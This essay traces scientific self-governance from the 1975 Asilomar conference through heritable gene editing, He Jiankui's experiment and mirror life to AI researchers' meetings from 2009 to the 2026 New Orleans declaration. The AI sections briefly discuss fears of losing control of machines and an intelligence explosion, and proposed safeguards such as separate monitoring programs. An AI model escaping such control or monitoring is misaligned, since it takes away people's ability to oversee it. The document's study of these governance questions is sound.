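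Grace found that the conference achieved its immediate aims. Scientists kept to the moratorium, the conference reached agreement, and laboratories followed the guidelines. As Grace points out, people study these actions today because they turned out to be important, so their success is weaker evidence than it seems. The ultimate aim was to prevent harm from recombinant organisms, but there was almost none to prevent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known this. Even if the organisers had thought the danger unlikely, they could still have been right to take precautions.

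Grace uses an example to consider whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. In it, organisms escape about once a month, and precautions halve the chance of an escape. If an escape gives people a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if one escape would devastate civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month.

It's also uncertain whether the participants would have closed down a field that looked truly dangerous. They wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation, and a sizeable minority believed that nobody should ever constrain science. They did forbid some experiments, but only a small part of those they wanted to do.

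Side benefits included safer laboratories in general, which Berg and Church both count among the main results, and greater public trust in scientists. But Baltimore thought that worrying about engineered weapons had probably distracted people from natural germs, which he considered more effective weapons.

The study also suggests that Asilomar is a limited guide to handling distant risks. The participants were dealing with experiments they could do that year, and Baltimore recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away.

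### What the organisers left out

Critics complained about the guest list first. Most participants stood to gain if the research continued, and few were specialists in public health or the environment. Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that nobody came from China or the global South. Berg answered that journalists made up more than a tenth of those present and could report all the bickering. The journalists did make the meeting more open, but they had no part in writing the rules.

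The organisers also excluded ethics and weapons. Inf'OGM (2025) quotes the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who objected in 1975 that nobody at Asilomar had explicitly considered where the research might lead, including the genetic engineering of humans. GMWatch (2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who said the conference had dealt with "the means, not the ends".

Berg and Singer reply that this was deliberate, because there was little time and human genetic engineering was too speculative to discuss usefully. They were probably right about that, and Berg and Baltimore both thought the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions.

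The reply is less convincing for weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have settled the matter, but the Soviet Union had recently started a large secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its friendly delegation were involved. One working group did warn about military uses and recommended banning them by treaty. A longer discussion would probably have achieved little, because the Soviet scientists were very unlikely to reveal the programme.

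Commercial uses already seemed close, and researchers from companies such as Merck and General Electric attended. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how commercial hopes had intensified the reaction to an earlier experiment that copied frog DNA in bacteria. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, the attempt at self-governance would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. This seems the most serious omission, because the participants were asking the public to trust their motives.

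Finally, critics say that the scientists wrote rules to forestall legislation, and the participants hardly deny it. Berg wrote in 2004 that they had a stake in not leaving the rules "to be set by others", and he and Singer list the absence of restrictive national laws among the benefits. It is less clear whether Asilomar was the reason for that absence. Berg told Grace that after Congress had taken up the subject, people lost interest in a ban because of the prospect of commercial products.

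### Berg's doubts about a repeat

Berg came to think that the Asilomar model would not work for later disputes. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), he argued that in the 1970s the issue was new to the public, and that the scientists had raised it themselves and settled it before a permanent opposition could form. Stem cells and genetically modified crops, by contrast, involved money, religion and deeply held values. He thought a conference on such questions was "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation" and that only politics could produce a compromise. An attempt at a similar process for stem-cell research failed.

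The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that a voluntary agreement was also easier in 1975 because the field was small, and that commercial pressure and fiercer competition would make one harder now. Biologists have nevertheless kept holding such meetings, most notably on heritable genome editing and mirror life.

### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents gathered at Asilomar for *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*. The main organisers, the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy, tried to bring in people missing from the original 1975 conference by inviting social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities. A fifth of the participants were young researchers. During the meeting, however, GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) publicised an open statement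 that challenged the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose.

The meeting covered five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and the public's role. In 1975 an overwhelming majority had voted for one set of rules, but this meeting didn't reach a single conclusion. Participants spent the next three months drafting 27 "entreaties", a word the organisers chose so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that each one needed the support of only 10% of the participants.

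One entreaty condemns biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had excluded from discussion. Two others, on using biotechnology in conservation, mostly set out the arguments on each side. The meeting hardly discussed several disputed topics, including modifying human embryos and making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Cobb, who took part, thinks the meeting inevitably fell short of its ambitions, whereas the 1975 conference had a single limited aim that a vote could achieve. He doesn't regard this as a failure, since argument and perhaps agreement can come later. But no funder like NIH is making the entreaties a condition of its grants.

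The entreaty on AI borrows most directly from the 1975 conference. It proposes levels of access to biological data for AI models, similar to the levels of containment for experiments, but states that these wouldn't be enough without other measures. A working group had discussed why. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences, had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but within a month of publication a user had put the data back and posted the resulting model online.

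## Biologists on heritable genome editing and mirror life

Paul Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work again, but in January 2015 he and David Baltimore joined a small meeting in Napa, California, that tried a similar approach to editing human embryos. Less than four years later, a scientist in China announced that he had done what the meeting had warned against. Biologists have since tried to stop work on bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, long before anyone can make them.

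### What a heritable edit is

Most gene therapy changes *somatic* cells, such as blood cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the changes. A heritable edit changes an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change to later generations. CRISPR, which Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues described as an editing tool in 2012, made such edits cheap and fairly easy. A piece of RNA guides a protein to a matching stretch of DNA. The protein cuts the DNA, and the cell's repair often disables the gene. But the protein sometimes cuts in the wrong place, or edits only some of an embryo's cells.

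### Napa and Washington

By the time of the Napa meeting, biologists had made heritable edits in mice and monkeys. The participants, all American, asked colleagues in a March 2015 *Science* article to strongly discourage any attempt to make edited babies, even in countries where the law might allow it, and called for a larger international meeting. Several authors had founded or advised CRISPR companies. The Innovative Genomics Institute credits the article with leading to a summit in Washington that December. In October, UNESCO's bioethics committee took a firmer line and opposed any edit that descendants would inherit (UN News, 2015).

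The American academies of science and medicine, the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosted the summit. Its conclusions, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), came from the organising committee alone, whereas at Asilomar the participants had voted. The committee wrote that it would be irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of heritable editing "unless and until" two conditions held:

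- researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues, with an appropriate understanding and balancing of risks, potential benefits and alternatives;
- there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

Any use would also need appropriate regulatory oversight. The committee judged that no proposed use met these criteria. Researchers could keep editing embryos in the laboratory, as long as they didn't use them to start a pregnancy. The committee also wanted regular reviews of the question and a standing international forum.

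The second condition was harder to meet, since it is unclear how anyone would measure a societal consensus or who would declare that one existed. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) reports that in 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague", and didn't call for an international ban. By November 2018 the organisers of the second summit had dropped societal consensus from their own criteria and were asking only for "attention to societal effects".

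### He Jiankui's experiment

On 26 November 2018, the day before that summit opened in Hong Kong, MIT Technology Review reported that a team in Shenzhen was editing embryos and implanting them. The biophysicist He Jiankui then announced that twin girls had been born. Another woman was already pregnant. His team had used CRISPR to try to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. The fathers in the trial had HIV, but the clinic washed their sperm, which is a reliable way to avoid infecting a child. By his own account, only one twin had the edit in both copies of the gene, so the other wouldn't be protected.

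He Jiankui knew the guidance well. In January 2017 Doudna invited him to a small meeting in California on the ethics of gene editing, where he said that creating edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval to create them. In Hong Kong the bioethicist Alta Charo, who had worked on the 2017 report, asked him over dinner whether he understood the principles in that report and a similar British one. He replied, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

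It is hard to see how he could have believed this, because the children had no medical need for the edit and the hospital later said that someone had probably forged the signatures on its approval. But the criteria didn't name anyone to judge whether an experiment met them. That left the decision to national regulators, and a researcher who avoided them could decide for himself.

### The people who knew

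Ryan Ferrell, who handled He Jiankui's publicity, counted about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. Some welcomed the plan and some did nothing. Several objected in private:

- Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, advised against the experiment and then urged him to go through the proper ethical and regulatory processes. On hearing of the pregnancy, Quake sent what read like congratulations.
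- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, told him that he was risking the child's health and asked not to be kept informed.
- Matthew Porteus, another author of the 2017 report, spent at least half an hour in January 2018 explaining angrily why the plan was wrong, and assumed that this had stopped it. The team had by then already tried to start one pregnancy.

None of the three went public. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, notes that scholars who had talked to He Jiankui defended their silence partly by saying they were unsure of his intentions. They also had no obvious place to report their concerns, because the Washington statement didn't specify whom scientists should alert. The project became public because a reporter found it in a Chinese clinical trial registry. Stanford later cleared Quake, Porteus and the bioethicist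 William Hurlbut, who had also tried to dissuade He Jiankui, but released no details of its review.

The summit's organisers, who included Porteus and the stem-cell scientist Pei Duanqing, called the announcement "unexpected". Porteus may well have been surprised, since he thought he had won the argument. But two of Cohen's unnamed sources said He Jiankui had told Pei about the implanted embryos a few months before the announcement, and that Pei had strongly criticised him. Pei declined to discuss it.

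### Sanctions

The Chinese government ordered the work to stop on 29 November, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company. *Making sense of it all* quotes the results of an official investigation, which state media reported in January 2019. Investigators found that he had forged ethical review papers and had arranged for healthy people to take blood tests in place of the couples, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. Cohen points out that the investigators published no supporting documents.

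On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two collaborators of illegal medical practice, finding among other things that none of them had the necessary medical qualification. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, according to sources the Science History Institute lists for its podcast on the case.

### Moratorium or pathway

In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the Hong Kong organisers called the procedure irresponsible and said that clinical trials were still too risky. But they didn't call for a moratorium, and they wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards such trials, with standards for the accuracy of edits and the competence of the people running the trials. Daley, an organiser and the dean of Harvard Medical School, told the summit that prohibition had clearly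 been right in 2015, when nobody understood the science well enough, and described the progress since then.

*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that in 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Charpentier and others responded by calling in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, though not on laboratory research with embryos. They wanted countries to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then to decide for themselves.

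Both sides opposed edited babies for the time being, so they differed little in practice. Charo asked whether anyone could believe that a committee's call for a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui. It probably wouldn't have, but it might have affected the sixty people around him. Quake could advise him to get ethical approval because the guidance allowed that someone might properly give it. If every leading academy had said that nobody could approve such an experiment yet, his friends would have had less reason to treat the experiment as a matter of following the right procedures.

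The historian Benjamin Hurlbut, William's son, goes further and argues that the 2017 report helped to produce the experiment, because a small elite committee had failed to set a clear enough limit. Richard Hynes, who helped write the report, disagrees, saying that He Jiankui ignored strict criteria and that the report had asked for government regulation as well as self-regulation. Hynes is right that the report didn't permit this experiment, but Hurlbut's complaint about vagueness still has some merit, since the committee had made the same complaint itself.

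The third summit, in London in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable at that time. Its organisers said the technique hadn't met the necessary standards of safety and efficacy, and rules for using it responsibly weren't in place. In May 2025 three professional and industry associations for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year international moratorium.

### Whether the norm failed

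Baltimore, who chaired the Hong Kong summit, told He Jiankui in person that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". Three years of summits and reports had produced a rule that everybody in the field knew, including He. The rule did not stop him, and dozens of people who might have exposed him kept quiet.

The reaction can also be read as enforcement. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling He Jiankui's research crazy, and almost nobody defended it. This must have shown others what would happen to them if they ran such an experiment. But scientists could only condemn and exclude him. The Chinese state imprisoned him under its medical law, and might not have done so without the international embarrassment. In a country that welcomed the work, condemnation might have been the only penalty.

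Better technology is now putting pressure on the norm. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes the use on embryos of base editing, a newer technique that has often outperformed earlier CRISPR methods. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a New York startup, Origin Genomics, was testing a way to repair disease-causing genes and hoped to prove that the benefits of using it in embryos outweigh the risks. The company may weaken the norm more than He Jiankui did, because it is asking for a change in public, which is how the Washington committee wanted people to proceed.

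### Mirror-image molecules

Many biological molecules are *chiral*, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed amino acids. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which have medical uses because the body's enzymes fit the natural shapes and can hardly break down the mirror ones. Two drugs made largely of mirror amino acids, degarelix and difelikefalin, are on the market, according to the Institut Pasteur.

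A mirror bacterium would be an entire living cell made of such molecules. Evolution couldn't produce one, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once, but a laboratory eventually might. In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explained in *Science* why this could be disastrous:

1. Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness. Such nutrients are common in nature and inside animals, so a mirror *E. coli* could live on them too.
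2. Bacteria regularly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut. A healthy immune system clears them.
3. To make antibodies, the immune system normally has to cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies, so mirror bacteria that got in might multiply unchecked.
4. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones, and many predators and natural antibiotics might fail as well. The bacteria could therefore persist in soil and water and keep infecting people, animals and plants.

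The third step is the most important and rests on tests of single molecules, since nobody has a mirror cell to test. The article acknowledges that its analysis is uncertain and claims only that lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species can't be ruled out.

The article also rejects weakened bacteria as a safeguard, although the Asilomar rules had relied on them. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but someone else could then remove that dependence fairly easily.

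### The warning of December 2024

Five years earlier, in February 2019, about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria emerged as a strong candidate, according to Stephen Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. That same year, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity risks, including mirror life. Ornes writes that someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group had suggested looking into it.

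The eventual warning had 38 authors from ten countries, including two Nobel laureates, and came with a 299-page technical report. One author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell herself, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. The authors write that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first. This makes the warning more credible than one from lifelong opponents of the research.

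They called for a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders not to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. Work on mirror drugs and most work on ordinary synthetic cells could continue. The restrictions would hold "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life isn't extraordinarily dangerous.

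### Meetings, funders and governments

Some of the authors now advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to continue the discussion. In June 2025 the fund and the Institut Pasteur held a conference in Paris. Nearly a hundred experts took part in its workshops, and they agreed that mirror life should not be created and that funders had an important role in preventing it. The University of Manchester has since held a meeting, and the organisers planned another in Singapore.

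By February 2026, several American funders had confirmed that they wouldn't support research aimed at creating mirror life, or had told the synthetic biologists they fund to avoid enabling it, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. Two of the warning's authors write in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped.

Official bodies have moved more slowly. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board and dated by ECOticias to March 2026, calls for a global forum to define red lines well before the technology is feasible. RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* notes that governments have not yet set out policy responses. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* advises working with China above all and avoiding secrecy, which it says would be unworkable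 and would make rivals suspicious.

### The dissenters

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in nature and wouldn't survive well. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he also doubts the value of raising an alarm so far in advance. David Bikard of the Institut Pasteur thinks the current data suggest that a mirror bacterium could survive, but acknowledges that the natural environment might be toxic to it.

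A workshop in Washington in September 2025 was much less unanimous than the Paris conference. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund had requested it, but a committee of the US National Academies planned it. The National Academies' proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record varied views on the threat and a lack of significant evidence for assessing it. One participant thought it too early to choose ways to reduce the risk. The agreement in Paris is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since the people who had issued the warning helped to organise the conference.

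Ellington nevertheless suggested at the workshop that making a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, so a mirror ribosome could be a step towards a mirror cell that copies itself. It might also be a convenient way to make mirror proteins for medicine. Few people seem to want a mirror bacterium, but a ban on mirror ribosomes could deprive researchers of something they do want, so a serious dispute is likely to start over ribosomes.

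Ellington may be right about how well a mirror bacterium would survive, but the case for not building one doesn't depend on settling that question. Chemists can make the useful molecules without it, so little would be lost by not building it, while a mistake could be irreversible.

### Restraint before and after a breach

The high cost of creating mirror life makes the halt much easier to keep. James Smith, the director of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. That much would be hard to raise if the main funders refused. By contrast, He Jiankui reportedly received $6 million in start-up funding when he returned to China, and he had found couples who wanted his help.

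This advantage may not last, because more people will be able to try to build a whole mirror cell as chemists learn to make the components more cheaply. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, who co-wrote the warning, imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror organism is perfectly safe because the company will keep it contained. George Church, another co-author, thinks that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from the published work.

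Scientists can't yet create mirror life, and so far nobody is known to have defied the halt on it. Heritable editing had a similar record until 2018. The rule against it then failed largely because those who learned of the breach had nobody obvious to tell. Adamala and colleagues don't say whom a biologist should alert on discovering that a colleague has begun to build a mirror cell.

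## Conferences and laboratories founded by AI researchers

Biologists warned about mirror life before anyone could build it. AI researchers had a similar chance in 2009, when a panel of them met at Asilomar, but they concluded that the public was worrying too much. Within six years many had changed their minds. Some wrote principles at conferences, while others founded laboratories that were supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of profit. Nobody had the power to enforce the principles, and the best-known laboratory, OpenAI, came to depend on investors.

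### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for the field. He commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel had 25 members, nearly all of them computer scientists. After months of emails and phone calls, 19 of them met at Asilomar on 21–22 February 2009, according to the AAAI.

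The society asked the panel whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, and what it thought of the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which computers design more intelligent computers, which then design even better ones. It also asked about legal and ethical problems, and whether researchers should adopt guidelines.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical about both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested explaining to the public why such outcomes were unlikely and why scientists were comfortable. It still wanted more research on how to check what complex systems might do. Some panellists also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that technical work could estimate its likelihood.

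The panel was more worried about nearer-term problems. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make malware that studied people for a long time and then acted in secret, though the chairs knew of no such case. It also asked who would be liable for an autonomous system's unforeseen and costly actions, and what would happen when machines appeared to care about people.

The chairs picked Asilomar partly for its association with the 1975 conference, but they were careful about the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium on fast-moving research, while AI researchers openly called their progress disappointing. The chairs had hoped for a final report as crisp as the one from 1975. The AAAI's page on the panel links to one report, by the chairs, along with slides and a New York Times article.

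The panel's most lasting product was a programme at Stanford University to assess AI every five years for a century. Horvitz persuaded the university to host it because he thought the questions were too large for one meeting. In the founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), he still expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would matter more than the dangers some people feared.

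By then Selman saw things differently. *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a conference in January 2015, described a change of mind among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, who now thought progress was accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Neural networks, whose core ideas Selman dated to the mid-1980s, had begun to work well once researchers had enough data and computing power. Selman noted that nobody had predicted this and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. So a panel of leading experts had misjudged the pace of their own field over about five years. This is a good reason to discount expert reassurance about timing, but also to doubt confident predictions of disaster by a particular date.

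### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

Selman was speaking in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz, Selman, Google's director of research and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google had bought the year before, among the members of the organising committee. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped to fund the conference. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission.

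The attendees included the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and Google's chief lawyer, as well as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for years. Selman recalled that in 2009 such warnings came from outside the field and the panel found them too alarmist. This time the organisers devoted a three-hour session to the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

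There was still no agreement on what to do. Selman pointed out that the biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments, which dealt with much of the danger. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomy. He preferred safeguards within the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program to monitor them.

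An open letter connected with the conference therefore called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, not for restraint. Many leading researchers signed it. Musk then gave the institute $10 million. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He may have been willing to donate anyway, but the signatures gave him a respectable reason.

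Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and 37 projects received them. The projects included work on how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, on keeping weapons under human control, and on AI policy at a new Oxford–Cambridge centre. Musk had limited the first round to $6 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the results but described some problems, including a rushed schedule. The institute had advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may have contributed to leading institutions withdrawing some strong proposals. Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was somewhat under-represented. The technique had just changed researchers' minds, and frontier AI now depends on it.

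Even so, this request for proposals was probably the most useful thing any of the conferences did. Open Philanthropy called it the first formal one in the field, and the grants gave academics a reason to take up a subject that many had regarded as science fiction. One grant went to a project led by Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student, who later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, though he might well have done that work without the grant.

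### Writing the Asilomar principles

Two years later the institute held a second conference, this time at Asilomar. More than a hundred people attended over two and a half days in January 2017, and the organisers wanted to find out whether the field had a shared vision at all. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they went about it:

1. They read existing reports on AI, listed the many views on how to manage it, and reduced these to a draft set of principles.
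2. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the draft heavily.
3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles. They improved some, added others and in several cases wrote competing versions.
4. The organisers surveyed everyone on every version, and kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the final twenty-three principles, with five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The participants agreed that applying AI to personal data "must not unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty" and that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Two principles concern racing. Under one, teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and the other reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous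 weapons should be avoided."

The 90% rule produced a text that almost everyone in the room could accept. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who took part, called it "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity", in a Gizmodo article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. But a threshold that high also removes anything specific enough for a tenth of the participants to object to. The biologists of 1975 specified what kind of laboratory a given experiment required, whereas the Asilomar principles set goals, and a company could accept all 23 without changing anything it was doing.

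Dan Weld, a computer scientist, signed despite reservations about one principle, which advises against strong assumptions about how capable AI could become. He said he agreed with it as a scientist but was bothered by the implication that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He considered this prospect a distraction from unemployment and terrorism.

### What happened to the two principles on racing

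No treaty has put the principle on weapons into effect. The Future of Life Institute reported that in September 2026, nearly ten years after the conference, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still asking states to start negotiating one. By then, armies already had the technology. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over whether the military could use Anthropic's AI in lethal weapons without human oversight. During the dispute, OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman had supported the Asilomar principles, obtained its own Pentagon contract.

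The principle on safety standards has fared little better. Altman, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed it, then ran companies that compete to build the most capable systems. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, told Nguyen that his former colleagues were now trying to reach human-level AI before their rivals, and to satisfy shareholders before they dealt with safety. They may have been sincere in 2017, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. The principle could work only if several companies slowed down together and could check on each other, and the conference set up no way for them to do so.

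The Asilomar AI Principles influenced other documents. "Principled Artificial Intelligence", a Harvard paper that compares dozens of AI ethics codes, counts them among the earliest, and a California resolution reprinted them (text on LegiScan). But the resolution only expressed support, and no funder or regulator required AI researchers to follow the principles, as the NIH had required the biologists it funded to follow its guidelines.

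### Blue and Hogan's objection

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the 2017 conference copied the faults of the 1975 one. Both times the organisers chose the experts and the experts wrote the rules, which the public could only read afterwards. People who develop a technology therefore decided what the debate about it would be. (Biologists and ethicists had returned to Asilomar in 2000 and concluded that the original model no longer suited their own field, partly because so much money was now involved.)

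Blue and Hogan think the AI version was worse in some ways. The biologists mostly had public funding and discussed laboratory safety, which they understood. Wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI organized the AI conference, which devoted a lot of time to superintelligence. Blue and Hogan trace this focus to *longtermism*, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They think the focus drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing, through surveillance and racial bias for example. They also name several prominent critics who were missing, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker. The biologists stopped their experiments before meeting to write rules, whereas the institute published principles first and didn't ask for a pause until 2023.

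The organisers defend their method in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* by arguing that meetings of experts from industry and universities "can significantly improve common understanding". They consulted the participants several times and published the principles and the talks. They could also have argued that the companies building the most advanced AI would find it easy to ignore rules they had no part in writing.

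Blue and Hogan's complaint about superintelligence is the least convincing part of their critique. Only five of the 23 principles concern the longer term, and others deal with privacy, the courts and sharing wealth. The longer-term dangers have also become less abstract. By January 2026, Aguirre could point to an AI model that was writing and improving its own code. The 2009 panel also fits their argument poorly, because it told people to worry less about distant dangers and more about present ones, much as Blue and Hogan would like, yet excluded the public just as thoroughly. Their contrast with 1975 flatters the biologists too much, since two universities had secretly sought a patent on the biologists' method.

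Their argument about industry is stronger. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference, warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominated a field "it will simply be too late" for his approach. In 2017 the companies helped to write principles and then competed as before. The institute seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, because it left the companies out of its next big attempt.

### New Orleans without the companies

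From 26 to 28 January 2026, about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel to agree on another set of principles. Nguyen reports that they didn't know who else was coming until they walked in. The participants included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, people who had worked to elect Bernie Sanders president, and supporters of Donald Trump. The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry, which Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's futures programme, called "a very deliberate design choice". She had noticed that companies' views came to dominate other meetings because of the companies' size and money.

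The participants agreed quickly, and even the least popular item had 94% support. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, explains that the coalition had written the text at several earlier workshops and came to New Orleans to ratify it, so the participants probably had less to settle there than that figure suggests.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the source of the right-hand column, has 33 principles. Aguirre said that it wasn't an attempt to redo Asilomar, but parts of it follow the 2017 wording closely, which makes the differences easy to see.

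| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | New Orleans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Develop it only for widely shared ideals and for all humanity | Prohibit it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| AI that improves itself | Apply strict safety and control measures | Do not build AI that can do this autonomously |
| Liberty | Do not curtail it "unreasonably" when using personal data | Do not curtail it, or freedom of speech, religious practice or association |
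| Legal status of AI | A question for research | No legal personhood |
| Harm caused by AI | People should be able to find out why it happened | They should also be able to find out who is responsible |

The new text is much stricter, and one likely reason is that few people at the meeting would have had to obey it. It calls for criminal penalties for some executives, which a meeting full of executives would have been unlikely to approve. However, the institute gave up the possibility of self-governance, since its 2026 guests can only put pressure on others. Its 2017 guests could have kept their principles themselves, though they mostly didn't.

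They have some means of doing so. Randi Weingarten, the president of a large teachers' union, worked on the text without attending. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety, but that a coalition of unions, churches and political opponents would make them nervous. The institute also launched an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million in five American states. Early in December 2026 the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. Whittaker, one of the critics whose absence Blue and Hogan had noticed, had endorsed it, as had Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference.

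Signing commits people only to "the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, added its own statement, in which it called for stronger labour rights and rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. The institute also cites a poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69% of whom wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. It had commissioned the poll to test its own statements, so the figure is weaker evidence than one from an independent survey.

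The meeting addressed only part of Blue and Hogan's objection. It included teachers, clergy and trade unionists, who had been missing before, but it was still secret and the institute still chose the guests. Participants worried a good deal about freedom. Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, recounts a discussion that compared large platforms to medieval manors, with ordinary people handing over their data for very little in return. The text hardly mentions coexistence between rival states, although a prohibition on superintelligence would need both China and the United States to agree.

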